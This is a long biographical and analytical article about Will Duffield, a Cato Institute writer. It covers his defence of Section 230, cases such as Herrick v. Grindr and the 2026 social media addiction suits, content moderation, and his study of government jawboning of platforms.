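# Will Duffield: his career at the Cato Institute and his work on online speech and AI

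## Education and roles at the Cato Institute

Will Duffield is an American writer on free speech and the public and private rules that govern the internet. He joined the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, as an intern in 2015, then worked there as a research assistant and later as a policy analyst. He is now an adjunct scholar, a title Cato gives to affiliated writers it lists separately from its policy scholars. Cato published his two main papers. The first, from 2021, defends Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. The second, from 2022, examines jawboning, in which officials informally pressure a private company, often with a threat, to do what they cannot legally order. He also commented on generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, in the first weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

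The Cato Institute was founded in 1977 and, according to its website, aims to promote policy based on individual liberty, limited government, free markets and peaceful international relations. It is nonpartisan and has no tie to the Libertarian Party, according to Ballotpedia's *Cato Institute*. It takes no government money. The institute's *2022 Cato Annual Report* (2023) puts its operating revenue for the year to March 2023 at about $57 million, with 86 percent from individuals and 3 percent from corporations. These shares are relevant because Duffield defends a law that large technology companies rely on, but they do not show who the individual donors are.

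Duffield works in Cato's small Center for Representative Government, where the institute's annual report for 2018 listed five people, including him. John Samples directs the Center, whose subjects, according to Cato Unbound's *John Samples*, are campaign finance regulation, the delegation of legislative authority, term limits and the political culture of limited government. That list doesn't include internet speech, but the subject is closely related to campaign finance because American courts treat limits on political spending as limits on speech. Cato's positions on the internet are not necessarily Duffield's, since other people there worked on technology in separate departments. Matthew Feeney ran a Project on Emerging Technologies in 2020, and Jennifer Huddleston was a technology policy fellow by 2023.

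### Dates and titles

The Cato Institute's undated staff biography, *Will Duffield*, gives the order of his jobs and lists his two degrees without years. The dates come from other sources. A Cato Institute interview with him, part of a series on former interns, gives his intern class. The institute's annual reports, including the one for 2020, contain staff lists. Duffield's articles on Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, give his title at the time, as in *Will Augmented Reality Present A Moderation Problem?* (2024).

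| Date | Degree or position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | BA, Sarah Lawrence College | Cato Institute staff biography |
| Unknown | Master's in political theory, London School of Economics | Cato Institute staff biography |
| Summer 2015 | Intern | Cato Institute alumni interview |
| By spring 2019 | Research assistant to John Samples | Cato Institute report for 2018, with accounts to March 2019 |
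| By January 2021 | Policy analyst | His paper of that month on Section 230; Cato Institute report for 2020, with a board list of May 2021 |
| Mid-2023 | Still policy analyst | Cato Institute report for 2022, with a board list of June 2023 |
| 23 July 2024 | Adjunct scholar | Techdirt byline, Duffield |
| 2026 | Still adjunct scholar | Cato Institute staff biography |

In the alumni interview, Duffield said he was happy "to be back" at Cato, so he must have left after his internship and later returned. A master's year in London could explain the gap, but this is a guess.

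Duffield was promoted from research assistant to analyst at some point between spring 2019 and January 2021. A book chapter of his that Cato published in April 2020 lists him as a research assistant, but that description may predate his promotion, because authors' notes go to the printer well before publication and the newest source in the chapter's footnotes is from February 2019. He moved from analyst to adjunct between June 2023 and 23 July 2024.

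Several other organisations still list Duffield as a policy analyst, his older title, on their pages about him. They include the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that hosted him on panels in 2021 and 2022; the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University; and the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group. The Federalist Society's page is the most likely to mislead, because it also advertises a preview, with Duffield, of Supreme Court hearings on 18 March 2024, which could suggest that he was an analyst that spring. But the society says that speakers mostly supply their own biographies and that it does not edit them, so the title could have been out of date by then.

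Neither Cato's biography of Duffield nor his 2024 byline names another employer. The 2022 report lists most adjuncts with a university, law firm or other think tank, but a few with only a town. One of those few, John Glaser, was listed as Cato's director of foreign policy studies in the 2020 report and as an adjunct in Beverly, Massachusetts, two years later. So Cato sometimes gives the title to people who have left its staff, which is the most likely explanation for Duffield's title too.

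### Political outlook

In the alumni interview, given while he was a research assistant, Duffield said he first heard of Cato in 2007, when he got a pocket constitution at an antiwar rally. Cato's annual Constitution Day events made him want to join. The internship showed him how messy lawmaking is, including how a committee can turn a bill against its original purpose, or leave it idle for months and then suddenly take it up again.

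When asked what he would change about the libertarian movement, Duffield began by arguing that libertarianism has its roots in liberalism and so is incompatible with ethno-nationalism and with paleo-conservatism, a nationalist and traditionalist strand of the American right. He thought libertarians were having to relearn this basic point, and he warned them against Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian economist with admirers in those circles.

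Duffield had also given up the non-aggression principle, which many libertarians treat as their foundation. It holds that nobody may start the use of force against another person or that person's property; force is legitimate only in defence. Strict adherents conclude that taxation is theft and that most regulation is wrong. Duffield once took the principle "quite seriously", but he came to think that it has argumentative force only with Lockeans, who already accept John Locke's view that individuals have natural rights over themselves and over what they make their own by labour. The principle cannot by itself settle who the aggressor is. If an owner drags a squatter out of a house, the answer depends on who rightly owns the house.

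His second complaint was that it doesn't deal with past unjust transfers. Suppose a family owns land that was stolen three generations ago. The principle now protects the family against anyone who tries to take the land back, even though their title began with the kind of act the principle condemns.

Duffield wanted local, "non-utopian" reforms. He thought reforming a zoning code, the local rules on what owners may build where, would do far more good than a campaign to abolish property taxes. He also wanted libertarians to worry less about the size of the government's budget and more about how far the state reaches into private affairs. He had supported "Ban the Box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, until he became convinced that they increased racial bias in hiring.

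He advised other former interns to build relationships outside the libertarian movement, because nonpartisan standing would make them more valuable. He seems to have followed his own advice. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which is not a libertarian organization, later published his analysis of *Murthy v. Missouri*, a Supreme Court case on government pressure on platforms.

### The law behind his subject

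As a research assistant, Duffield studied the "First Amendment implications of international, private speech intermediaries" and tried to strengthen the case for a self-governing internet, one whose rules come mainly from its companies and users.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government, not private companies. The text refers only to Congress, but the courts have extended it to the states and to public officials generally. A mayor who orders a resident to delete a post criticising him raises a constitutional problem, but the resident has no First Amendment claim against Facebook if it deletes the same post under its own rules.

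An intermediary is a company that carries other people's speech or payments, such as a social media platform, a web host or a bank. Posting a photo online takes many more intermediaries than printing a handbill, from the maker of the phone to the owner of the cables, and any of them could refuse service. In *A Libertarian Vision for Digital Expression*, a book chapter from his years as a research assistant, Duffield observed that the more important an intermediary is, the less it tends to use this power. AT&T, for example, rarely cares what passes through its wires. Payment companies were an exception that worried him, because speakers who cannot collect money from their audience have less time to speak. He was still discussing pressure on such intermediaries in 2020, in a podcast interview titled *Will Duffield* with Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group.

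Content moderation covers decisions by a platform or its users about which posts stay up, who sees them and who may post. Examples include a spam filter blocking junk messages, a gardening forum removing arguments about football, and a user blocking a harasser.

Under Section 230, a 1996 US law, websites and their users are not treated as the publisher or speaker of content that others provide. If a customer falsely writes on a review site that a local baker has a conviction for fraud, the baker can sue the customer for defamation, but a suit against the site will fail because someone else wrote the post. A newspaper that printed the same accusation as a letter to the editor would not have this protection, and neither would the review site if one of its own employees had written the post. The law places responsibility on the author, so the site can host millions of posts that nobody on its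 staff has read.

### The chapter on a decentralized internet

According to Cato's biography, Duffield has done work for the *Cato Journal* and for the British organizations Volteface, the Legatum Institute and the Adam Smith Institute. The biography also lists his chapter on internet decentralization in *Visions of Liberty*, a collection that Aaron Ross Powell and Paul Matzko edited for Cato in 2020. That chapter is almost certainly *A Libertarian Vision for Digital Expression*, which is on the same subject, is identified in its text as a chapter and appears on Libertarianism.org, a Cato website.

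Duffield starts by distinguishing two senses of free speech. Americans, he writes, have more freedom from state interference with their speech than anyone in history, but their "positive" freedom, the actual ability to speak and find listeners, is still imperfect. Libertarians normally leave the positive sense to their opponents, who use it to argue for government help. Duffield wants technology to provide that ability.

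Duffield worries about chokepoints. When a private company refuses to carry someone, the speaker can usually go elsewhere, perhaps to a smaller audience. Companies might agree on common bans, but he doubts they could exclude anyone completely without a way to punish those that broke the agreement. A state can, because it can coerce all the intermediaries at once. It can forbid certain words, tax social media users, or make platforms legally responsible for what users post, as Germany did with its NetzDG law and the United States did for sex trafficking and prostitution with FOSTA. It can also pressure companies informally. Because the big platforms are international, they may combine different countries' prohibitions into rules stricter than any single country wanted.

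As a remedy, Duffield proposes replacing companies with protocols, shared technical standards that nobody has to own. Email is built on such protocols, so anyone can run a mail server and no single company can expel a person from email entirely. Duffield wants the same for publishing, payments and online identity. He acknowledges several reasons this had not happened. People like having platforms handle setup, security and disputes. In a decentralized system, users must look after their own cryptographic keys, and it is hard to pay the people who keep free software running when anyone can use it without contributing.

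His main example is the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), which spreads copies of a file over many computers and sends each reader to a nearby one. If the authorities seize one machine, the others still serve the file. A companion currency, Filecoin, pays people for lending their disk space. In the chapter, an Ethereum blockchain tracks where the copies are, but IPFS actually uses its own distributed index. This mistake has little effect on the argument. When Turkey blocked Wikipedia in 2017, Turks could still read a copy through IPFS. Censors could also cut the cables, so Duffield would add satellites and mesh networks, in which neighbours' phones and thermostats pass messages along.

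Duffield expected people to move to decentralized services in groups, each after its own dispute with a platform. Sex workers had already set up a server on Mastodon, a decentralized social network similar to Twitter, after FOSTA passed. He feared that the first arrivals would give the technology a bad name and that legislators would stifle it while its users were still few and unpopular. He grew more cautious about timing. In a September 2021 Techdirt essay about banks and the subscription site OnlyFans, he called the decentralized alternatives "unworkably convoluted" for the moment.

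In this future, users would moderate what they see by choosing their own block lists and filters, so one person could look at a cousin's holiday photos without seeing the cousin's political posts. Libel and nonconsensual pornography would stay illegal, and the state would have to pursue the person who posted them. Duffield accepts that this would put anonymity under pressure, since the authorities would need to identify that person. He offers less to the victim. The baker in the example above could win against the lying customer, but the court's order would fail for the same reason Turkey's censorship did, and the lie would remain on thousands of hard drives whose owners do not know they hold it.

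He does raise one hard case, that some liberals may regret losing Mark Zuckerberg's power to limit the voice of Myanmar's generals. He answers that publishing tools only reveal existing discontent and do not turn satisfied citizens against their governments. He gives no evidence for this, and it does not really address the case, because the generals were a powerful arm of the state, not discontented citizens, and they used Facebook against a minority.

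## Defence of Section 230 and of moderation by platforms and users

Product liability law makes a maker or seller pay when a defective product harms someone. In the late 2010s, lawyers began using it against websites. Section 230 stopped them from suing a site as the publisher of a user's post, so they argued that the site was a badly designed product. Duffield (2021) warned in *Circumventing Section 230* that if courts accepted this argument, lawsuits would force platforms to change their design one feature at a time.

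Duffield argues that Section 230 mainly benefits users, in reply to politicians of both parties who had called it a gift to technology companies. He reasons that people can speak online only with tools that someone is willing to supply, and that few people would have made printing presses if the makers of movable type had been liable for how others arranged the letters.

He also discusses the two rulings that led Congress to pass Section 230. In 1991 a federal court held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York court held that its competitor Prodigy was liable as a publisher, because it did delete offensive messages. A company was therefore safer if it moderated nothing. Section 230 removed this perverse incentive by letting companies moderate without becoming liable for what they missed.

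### Herrick v. Grindr

In 2015 Matthew Herrick met a man, known in the case as J.C., on Grindr, a dating app for gay men that shows users who is nearby. Herrick closed his account that year. After they broke up, J.C. created Grindr profiles in Herrick's name and invited men to his home and workplace, some of them for violent sex. More than a thousand men responded. Herrick filed 14 police reports and obtained a protective order, which the police did not enforce. According to court papers quoted in MediaPost's *grindr prevails in battle over online harassment*, he also asked Grindr for help about 50 times, and the company ignored him each time.

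Herrick sued in January 2017. The same day, a New York state court ordered Grindr to disable the false accounts, but Grindr moved the case to federal court, where the judge refused to extend the order. Herrick then added product liability claims. His lawyers argued that Grindr lacked common safety software, such as tools to recognise a banned user's phone or block VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from. They also argued that Grindr should have warned people that stalkers could use the app to harm others. On this theory, the claims rested on defects in Grindr's software, not on J.C.'s speech.

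The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, disagreed in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). It applied a three-part test, under which Section 230 protects a defendant if it provides an interactive computer service, if the claim is based on information from someone else, and if the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher of that information. Herrick had conceded the first part. On the second, the judges found that his claims arose from the profiles and messages of his ex-boyfriend, J.C. On the third, they reasoned that the missing safety features mattered to Herrick only because they would have made it harder for J.C. to post the profiles or easier for Grindr to remove them. Because deciding what to keep off a site is a publisher's work, they concluded that the design claim would treat Grindr as a publisher.

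The claim about warnings was also weak because a warning to Herrick would not have changed what J.C. did. Herrick had joined Grindr in 2011 and left more than a year before the harassment began.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Herrick's appeal in October 2019. *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit*, a 2019 post on Eric Goldman's blog, called that court's decision a "powerful endorsement" of protection for design choices. But the judges issued it as a summary order, which does not bind later courts, and Duffield does not mention this limit.

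Duffield agrees with the judges' reasoning and also objects to the remedy. If Grindr had to block VPNs, it would shut out men in countries that censor the app. If it had to identify returning phones, the governments of Iran and Saudi Arabia, where homosexuality can carry the death penalty, could demand or steal that information. He thinks that the police failed Herrick and that the lawsuit drew attention away from them.

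### Neutral tools and the law on guns

Duffield's main concept is the neutral tool, a feature that is open to everyone and has some lawful use, even if people can misuse it. People don't blame a hammer's maker when someone uses the hammer as a weapon. Bank robbers have tried to use Uber for a getaway, but most passengers are going to work or to see friends.

The concept has limits. Silk Road, an online drug market, did not qualify because its trade was overwhelmingly illegal. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, lost protection for part of its service because it had helped to create unlawful content by requiring users to give the information that made their listings discriminatory.

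A platform also differs from a hammer maker in that it can take its product back, by closing a user's account. Duffield accepts this difference but denies that the power to moderate should create a duty to moderate. A filter that is wrong less than 1 percent of the time would still flag millions of harmless messages on a service that reviews billions a day. Limiting who can join has drawbacks too. Facebook was easier to govern when it admitted only people with Harvard email addresses, but it was less useful, even to them.

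Duffield then compares Section 230 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a 2005 law that shields gun makers and sellers from many lawsuits over the criminal misuse of guns. Congress passed it after a series of suits that treated making and selling modern firearms as negligent in itself. Both laws protect companies, but Duffield argues that the benefit goes to individuals, who could not exercise a constitutional right if nobody dared to supply the means. He makes the comparison partly to answer Senator Ted Cruz, who had said that no other industry enjoyed such immunity.

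It is a good answer to Cruz, but it supports Duffield less on design claims. The gun law still allows suits over design or manufacturing defects that injure someone during ordinary use, though generally not when the shooting was a crime. A similar rule for platforms would protect Grindr, since J.C.'s conduct was probably criminal, but not a company whose product harms people who use it as intended.

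Duffield's second case involves guns directly. In October 2012 Radcliffe Haughton shot seven people at a spa in Wisconsin, including his ex-wife, Zina Daniel Haughton. A restraining order barred him from buying a gun, but he had found a private seller through Armslist, a website for gun advertisements. Zina's daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, sued Armslist over its design. She objected that buyers could search specifically for private sellers, who did not have to run background checks, and that the site imposed no waiting period. A Wisconsin appeals court allowed the suit in 2018, but the state's supreme court rejected it the next year. Duffield agrees with the supreme court. Wisconsin did not require background checks or waiting periods for private sales, and he sees no reason to expect a website to impose stricter rules than the state does.

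### Design as the company's own conduct

The opposing case begins with the wording of Section 230, which covers information "provided by another". Users write the posts, but the platform writes the search filters and decides whether its app can recognise a banned phone. On this view, the platform is responsible for those design choices even when users supply the content. The Wisconsin appeals court used this reasoning when it found that Armslist's design features were content Armslist itself had created.

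On this view, a company's duty to make a reasonably safe product is separate from any duty to check what users say, and the company can often meet the first without reading or deleting any posts. Danielle Citron, then a law professor at Boston University, applied the argument to Grindr. The company had told Herrick that it could not keep people from coming back, and Citron replied that it was unable to do so because of how it had chosen to design its product.

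Another argument is that a platform has less reason to spend money on preventing harm if nobody can sue it, even though it knows its own software and can often prevent harm more cheaply than a victim can. C.A. Goldberg's *Matthew Herrick v Grindr LLC*, a page by one of the law firms that represented Herrick, says that the threat of lawsuits "keeps companies in line" and likens the platforms' freedom to a society without criminal laws. Herrick had already gone to the police 14 times, so telling him to rely on them was not much help.

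Duffield's best answer is that a court hearing from one victim may not hear from the users abroad whom a new safety feature would endanger. This argument works well against compulsory VPN blocking, but less well against a narrower demand, such as removing the profiles Herrick reported. Grindr could have done that without tracking anyone in Iran, although stopping J.C. from making new profiles might have required some tracking.

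His argument about causation is weaker. He says the claims are speech claims because Herrick's injuries came from what J.C. posted. But nearly every harm on a social platform involves something a user posted, so this test would excuse almost any design, however careless. Duffield accepts one limit in an endnote to the paper on the Cato Institute website. If Grindr itself had given Herrick's live location to J.C., as Herrick alleged in a claim Duffield finds implausible, Section 230 would not have protected it. He doesn't fully explain why a company should lose protection for supplying harmful information but apparently not for supplying a harmful feature.

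After the Second Circuit's ruling, Courthouse News quoted Herrick's lawyer Tor Ekeland calling on Congress to act. Citron and Benjamin Wittes, a writer on law, had already proposed an amendment under which platforms would keep their immunity only if they took reasonable steps against unlawful uses that clearly cause serious harm. Duffield objects that courts would disagree about what is reasonable, and that platforms would try to satisfy every court. He also fears that some new services would never start. Citron and Wittes predicted that Omegle, a site that paired strangers for video chats, would probably lose its immunity.

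Omegle closed in 2023 without any such amendment. It had just settled a product liability suit brought by a woman who was 11 when the site paired her with a man who went on to abuse her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, had also represented Herrick.

### Product liability suits since 2021

Duffield's paper mentioned a pending suit against Snapchat, probably *Lemmon v. Snap*. The parents who sued had lost their sons in a high-speed car crash and blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. In May 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the suit proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted. Duffield had called this distinction between a platform's design and its users' posts false.

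*Gonzalez v. Google* was a Supreme Court case about whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. Before the Court took up the question, Duffield gave background on the law in a Cato Institute podcast. A related episode with his colleague Thomas Berry was about whether the law protects platforms' use of algorithms. In May 2023 the Court resolved the case without ruling on Section 230.

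The largest test of Section 230 has come from lawsuits over social media addiction. Legal Theory Blog's *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects* (2026) carries the abstract of a study by Caitlin Burke of Stanford, who examined 70 complaints against Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and others. She found that the plaintiffs attributed their injuries to features such as notifications, recommendations and image filters, which opened a way around Section 230. Unlike Herrick, whose case involved abuse by another user, J.C., these plaintiffs object to the effects on children of using the apps as their designers intended.

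On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the first of these cases to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically.

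Meta's reply resembles Duffield's argument. Meta told the judge that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This argument has some merit, since nobody would scroll through an empty feed, but it does not show that the platforms' design is harmless. Nobody would visit a casino without prizes either, and the casino's design could still be harmful. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, so the Section 230 question is not yet settled.

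In August the Ninth Circuit made such suits harder to stop early. Meta had appealed after a trial judge refused to dismiss claims against it under Section 230. The appeals court held that it could not hear the case yet because, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* put it, the law provides "a defense to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit". Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026) reported that thousands of suits could continue. Trial judges can still dismiss cases under Section 230, but a company that loses at that stage may have to go to trial before it can appeal.

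Cope (2026) objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that this would mean long and costly litigation for small and large services. Mike Masnick (2026) argued in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230* that early dismissal was the main value of the law. Duffield had made a related point in 2021, when he quoted an older Ninth Circuit warning about websites suffering "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Lawsuits that Meta can easily afford could bankrupt a hobby forum before it won.

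Most of the later cases have settled. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) gives a total of up to $18 billion for nearly every state and territory. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. In the autumn it settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap did the same on 2 November.

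Plaintiffs have not won everywhere. A California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The year's largest award, a $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico, was based on a jury's finding that the company had misled users about their privacy and its handling of hate speech, not on the design of its platforms.

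Duffield was right that product claims could get around Section 230 and lead platforms to change their designs. It is too early to say whether the changes will limit speech as much as he feared. Some might not limit it much, since a teenager can still watch any video on YouTube with autoplay off.

### Who should moderate

Section 230 leaves companies free to moderate as they like. Duffield defends that freedom, but he would prefer them to let users do more of the moderation. He made this case most directly in December 2021, in *A Grope In Meta's Space*, a Techdirt article about Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual reality world.

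A woman testing Horizon Worlds reported that another user groped her avatar within a minute of her arrival, while others encouraged him. The Verge, a technology news site, relayed Meta's finding that she had not used safety features such as blocking. Duffield republished her own account, which says that she did block the man. A "guide", an experienced user whom Meta had trained and certified, failed to help her and moved away across the map. Duffield concluded that the blocking tool had worked but that the platform's supervision had failed.

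The woman asked for a personal bubble that would push other avatars away from her. Duffield thought this would create new opportunities for abuse. If avatars could push others back, a group could block a doorway or trap someone in a corner, a familiar problem in online games. Horizon's avatars passed through one another, so they couldn't trap anyone this way.

He was right to correct the record, but blocking ended the harassment only after it had happened, and the woman wanted to prevent it. Meta evidently thought prevention was worth trying, because in February 2022 it introduced a default distance of about four feet between avatars.

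In *The Right To Advertise?*, from February 2024, Duffield wrote about governments that want to take moderation decisions away from companies. A Texas law restricted large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and NetChoice, a technology trade group, challenged it in *NetChoice v. Paxton*. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, defended the law, arguing that social media is open to everyone, like a shopping mall, and so has weaker speech rights than a newspaper. The Supreme Court had once let a state require a mall to admit political speakers, but it had refused to let Florida make the *Miami Herald* print a politician's reply.

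Duffield and a co-author responded by buying an advertisement in the *Miami Herald*. They opened an account, scheduled the advertisement and paid within minutes, though the newspaper still had to approve it. Printing it would show that newspapers are open to anyone who pays, while refusing it would show that an open publication can still choose what to carry. The exercise illustrates their argument cleverly but does not really test it, since no result could have counted against them. It also gives little weight to the difference between a newspaper that can review each advertisement before printing it and a platform that publishes most posts without seeing them first.

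The Supreme Court decided the case on 1 July 2024, together with a similar one from Florida. It sent both back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform is engaged in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that Texas could not override those choices to get the balance of views it preferred. The majority relied heavily on the *Miami Herald* case. Duffield's side therefore won on the main principle but did not get a final judgment.

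That victory complicated the argument of his earlier paper. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered a suit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a dangerous "challenge" that the app recommended to her. The judges reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they are not information provided by another, and Section 230 does not protect them. Duffield had called such features neutral tools in 2021 and defended platforms' editorial choices in 2024. He could answer that Congress meant to protect companies that edit, as Prodigy did. Still, the more a feed expresses the company's own views, the harder it is to call it a neutral tool.

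His July 2024 article, *Will Augmented Reality Present A Moderation Problem?*, is about glasses that lay digital images over the real world. Users could attach pictures or animations to a church, an embassy or an ex-husband's house. Moderators would have to judge something closer to public art than to text, and its meaning would depend on where it appeared. They might have to decide whether a pair of animated arms was hugging or groping. Duffield again wants users to control what they see, with separate layers for the public, followers and close friends.

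This would protect the person wearing the glasses but do less for the ex-husband, who might not use the service and could not block what other people saw on his house. Similarly, Herrick had left Grindr before J.C. created the profiles, and blocking them on his own phone would not have stopped anyone from coming to his door.

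## Study of government pressure on social media companies

Section 230 and the First Amendment leave moderation to private companies, but politicians can still pressure them. Duffield (2022), in *Jawboning against Speech*, defined jawboning as the inappropriate use of official speech to compel private action. An official who lacks the legal power to do something threatens to use a power he does have, such as prosecuting, regulating or legislating, to make someone else do it.

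The definition of jawboning has four parts: an official, a demand, a private intermediary that can meet the demand, and a threat. The term was used earlier in economic policy, where it involved all of these except the intermediary. In 1962 President Kennedy couldn't set the price of steel, but he could threaten steelmakers with investigations and the loss of government contracts if they raised it. The name refers to Samson, who in the Bible kills a thousand men with the jawbone of a donkey.

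In jawboning, the threatened penalty usually has little to do with the demand. Duffield used this as a rough test in a November 2022 interview with the free-speech group FIRE (*'So to Speak' podcast transcript*). A politician who threatens to break up Facebook because it won't ban a particular broadcaster is jawboning, since each piece of the company could still host him, whereas a politician who proposes a law against speech he dislikes is legislating, even if the law may be a bad one.

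### What courts will punish

In everyday use, jawboning means any improper demand by an official, but courts look for a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors notices about titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban books, but the notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions to the state's attorney general. The Supreme Court held that the notices violated the First Amendment.

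A federal appeals court applied the rule to the internet in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015). Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close Backpage, a classified ad site with many ads for prostitution. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, which stopped processing payments to the site. Dart had no authority over the card companies and did not directly threaten to prosecute them. But he wrote as sheriff, told them to "cease and desist" and cited their legal duties, and the court found that this implied a threat. Duffield's statement that the law requires an "explicit" threat is a little too strict, as his own account of the case shows.

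Much pressure still falls outside the rule. A company may remove a post after a polite request, or because it can guess what powerful people want. The law professor Eugene Volokh similarly told the Senate Commerce Committee in October 2025 that it can be hard to tell whether a request carries an unspoken "or else".

A second Supreme Court case makes the law less clear. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), about nursing homes, held that a state is responsible for a private decision only if it has used coercive power or given so much encouragement that the decision is really the state's. Duffield prefers *Bantam Books* for cases about speech, because a judge can recognise a threat without working out why a company acted.

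### The demands on Facebook in 2021

Duffield's main example comes from July 2021. The surgeon general, Vivek Murthy, issued advice on health misinformation with eight guidelines for platforms. Jen Psaki, the White House press secretary, said Facebook should remove harmful posts faster, and that people banned from one platform should not remain on others. President Biden accused Facebook of "killing people", a remark Duffield misdates to August. A few days later, a television interviewer asked Kate Bedingfield, the White House communications director, about getting rid of Section 230. She replied that the White House was reviewing it and that platforms should be held accountable.

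The officials' demand easily meets most of the definition. They spoke for the president, and they wanted Facebook to do something the government could not do itself. The demand was also specific. Psaki repeated a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that about 12 people produced 65 percent of anti-vaccine misinformation on social media. Duffield thinks those people's claims about vaccines were almost certainly false, but the First Amendment protects most false statements, and a president may not single out individual speakers to suppress.

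The threat is the weakest part. Repealing Section 230 would not have made vaccine misinformation illegal, but it would have exposed Facebook to lawsuits over everything its users posted. Duffield called this a "roundabout" threat, and only Congress could have carried it out. He added that the administration had other ways to hurt Facebook, including an antitrust case. (He attributes the case to the Justice Department, but the Federal Trade Commission had brought it.)

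By March 2024 he was more doubtful. In the Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Preview*, he said that the official who had raised Section 230 had no power to change it. He did not think the pressure was strong enough to make the platforms' decisions count as the government's own, partly because private groups had asked for the same removals.

People who worked at the companies disagree about how much such pressure mattered. Two former members of Facebook's policy staff wrote for the Knight Institute (2023) that officials had jawboned them "routinely". Twitter's former head of site integrity wrote in the Knight Institute's *Getting the Facts Straight* (2023) that it was surreal to hear that his decisions were not his own. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the pressure on Facebook was wrong and that he regretted not speaking out, as Reason (2024) reported. But he also wrote that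 removing posts had been the company's decision.

### Why officials apply pressure and companies give in

Duffield's explanation begins with what Volokh called "cheap speech". Social media lets almost anyone publish, so many more people say things that others want suppressed. Turkey and Germany responded with laws. American politicians face the same demands from voters, but courts would strike down such laws, so politicians pressure the companies. Pressure is also easier than legislation because a single senator can apply it without a majority.

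This explains why American officials might prefer pressure to law, but jawboning can occur without a strong First Amendment. The paper mentions Stanford law professor Daphne Keller's scale of government pressure, which works better internationally because the harsher forms are rare in the United States.

Companies give in because one user is worth very little to them and a hostile government could cost them a great deal. Duffield had already made this argument about banks in Techdirt's *Bankers As Content Moderators* (2021). In August 2021 OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, announced that it would ban pornography because banks were refusing to handle its payments. It reversed the decision within a week, after banks gave it assurances, according to *OnlyFans tries to win back its spurned lovers* (Hackett and Harty, 2021).

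OnlyFans was paying its creators more than $300 million a month. Bank of New York Mellon, one of the banks it blamed, handled about a trillion dollars a day, so losing the business would have barely affected it. Keeping OnlyFans, however, could have brought bad publicity and questions from regulators. Regulation also makes it expensive to start a rival bank or payment company, so a customer that the existing ones reject has few alternatives. Duffield points out that hundreds of companies register web addresses, but there are only a handful of major payment processors.

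Duffield does not identify any official who demanded the OnlyFans ban, so the ban does not meet his definition of jawboning. But officials have exploited the same weakness. Under Operation Choke Point, federal regulators threatened banks with poor ratings and fines if they ignored guidance about "risky" customers, including gun dealers, payday lenders and pornographic actors. The programme officially ended in 2017, though Duffield thinks it continued to influence how banks treated those businesses.

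His other example is WikiLeaks. After it published leaked American diplomatic cables, Senator Joe Lieberman pressed its suppliers to drop it. WikiLeaks quickly found web hosts in Europe, beyond Lieberman's reach, but replacing its banks was harder. Even PostFinance, in Switzerland, refused its business. Duffield attributes this to American influence over global finance, although PostFinance said that Julian Assange, the WikiLeaks founder, had given a false address. WikiLeaks turned to Bitcoin, which worked for donations to a small organization but would have been difficult for a business the size of OnlyFans.

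### Sixty-two demands

For the 2022 paper, Duffield collected 62 demands that officials made of platforms and other intermediaries from 2016 to early 2021, mostly in eight congressional hearings. Facebook received 41 of them, Twitter 25 and Google 18, and 17 demands went to more than one company. The number and variety of demands grew from 2018 on.

Duffield warns that his set of demands is not representative and that only one of them was made in private. Still, he thinks it more likely that jawboning grew than that it merely moved into public view. The rise may also reflect his method, because a count based on hearings goes up when Congress holds more of them. Some of the demands came without a threat, so the list mixes jawboning with milder pressure. Duffield dates the revival of jawboning to 2017, but Bambauer had already called it pervasive online in *Against Jawboning*, a 2015 law review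 article.

The mildest examples are leading questions, as when Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Google's chief executive whether an engineer who had criticised her still worked there. Other politicians wanted platforms to carry more speech. In May 2020 President Trump said that Republicans would "strongly regulate" social media companies or close them down rather than let them silence conservatives. Some Democrats then urged the companies to resist Republican bullying and added warnings of their own.

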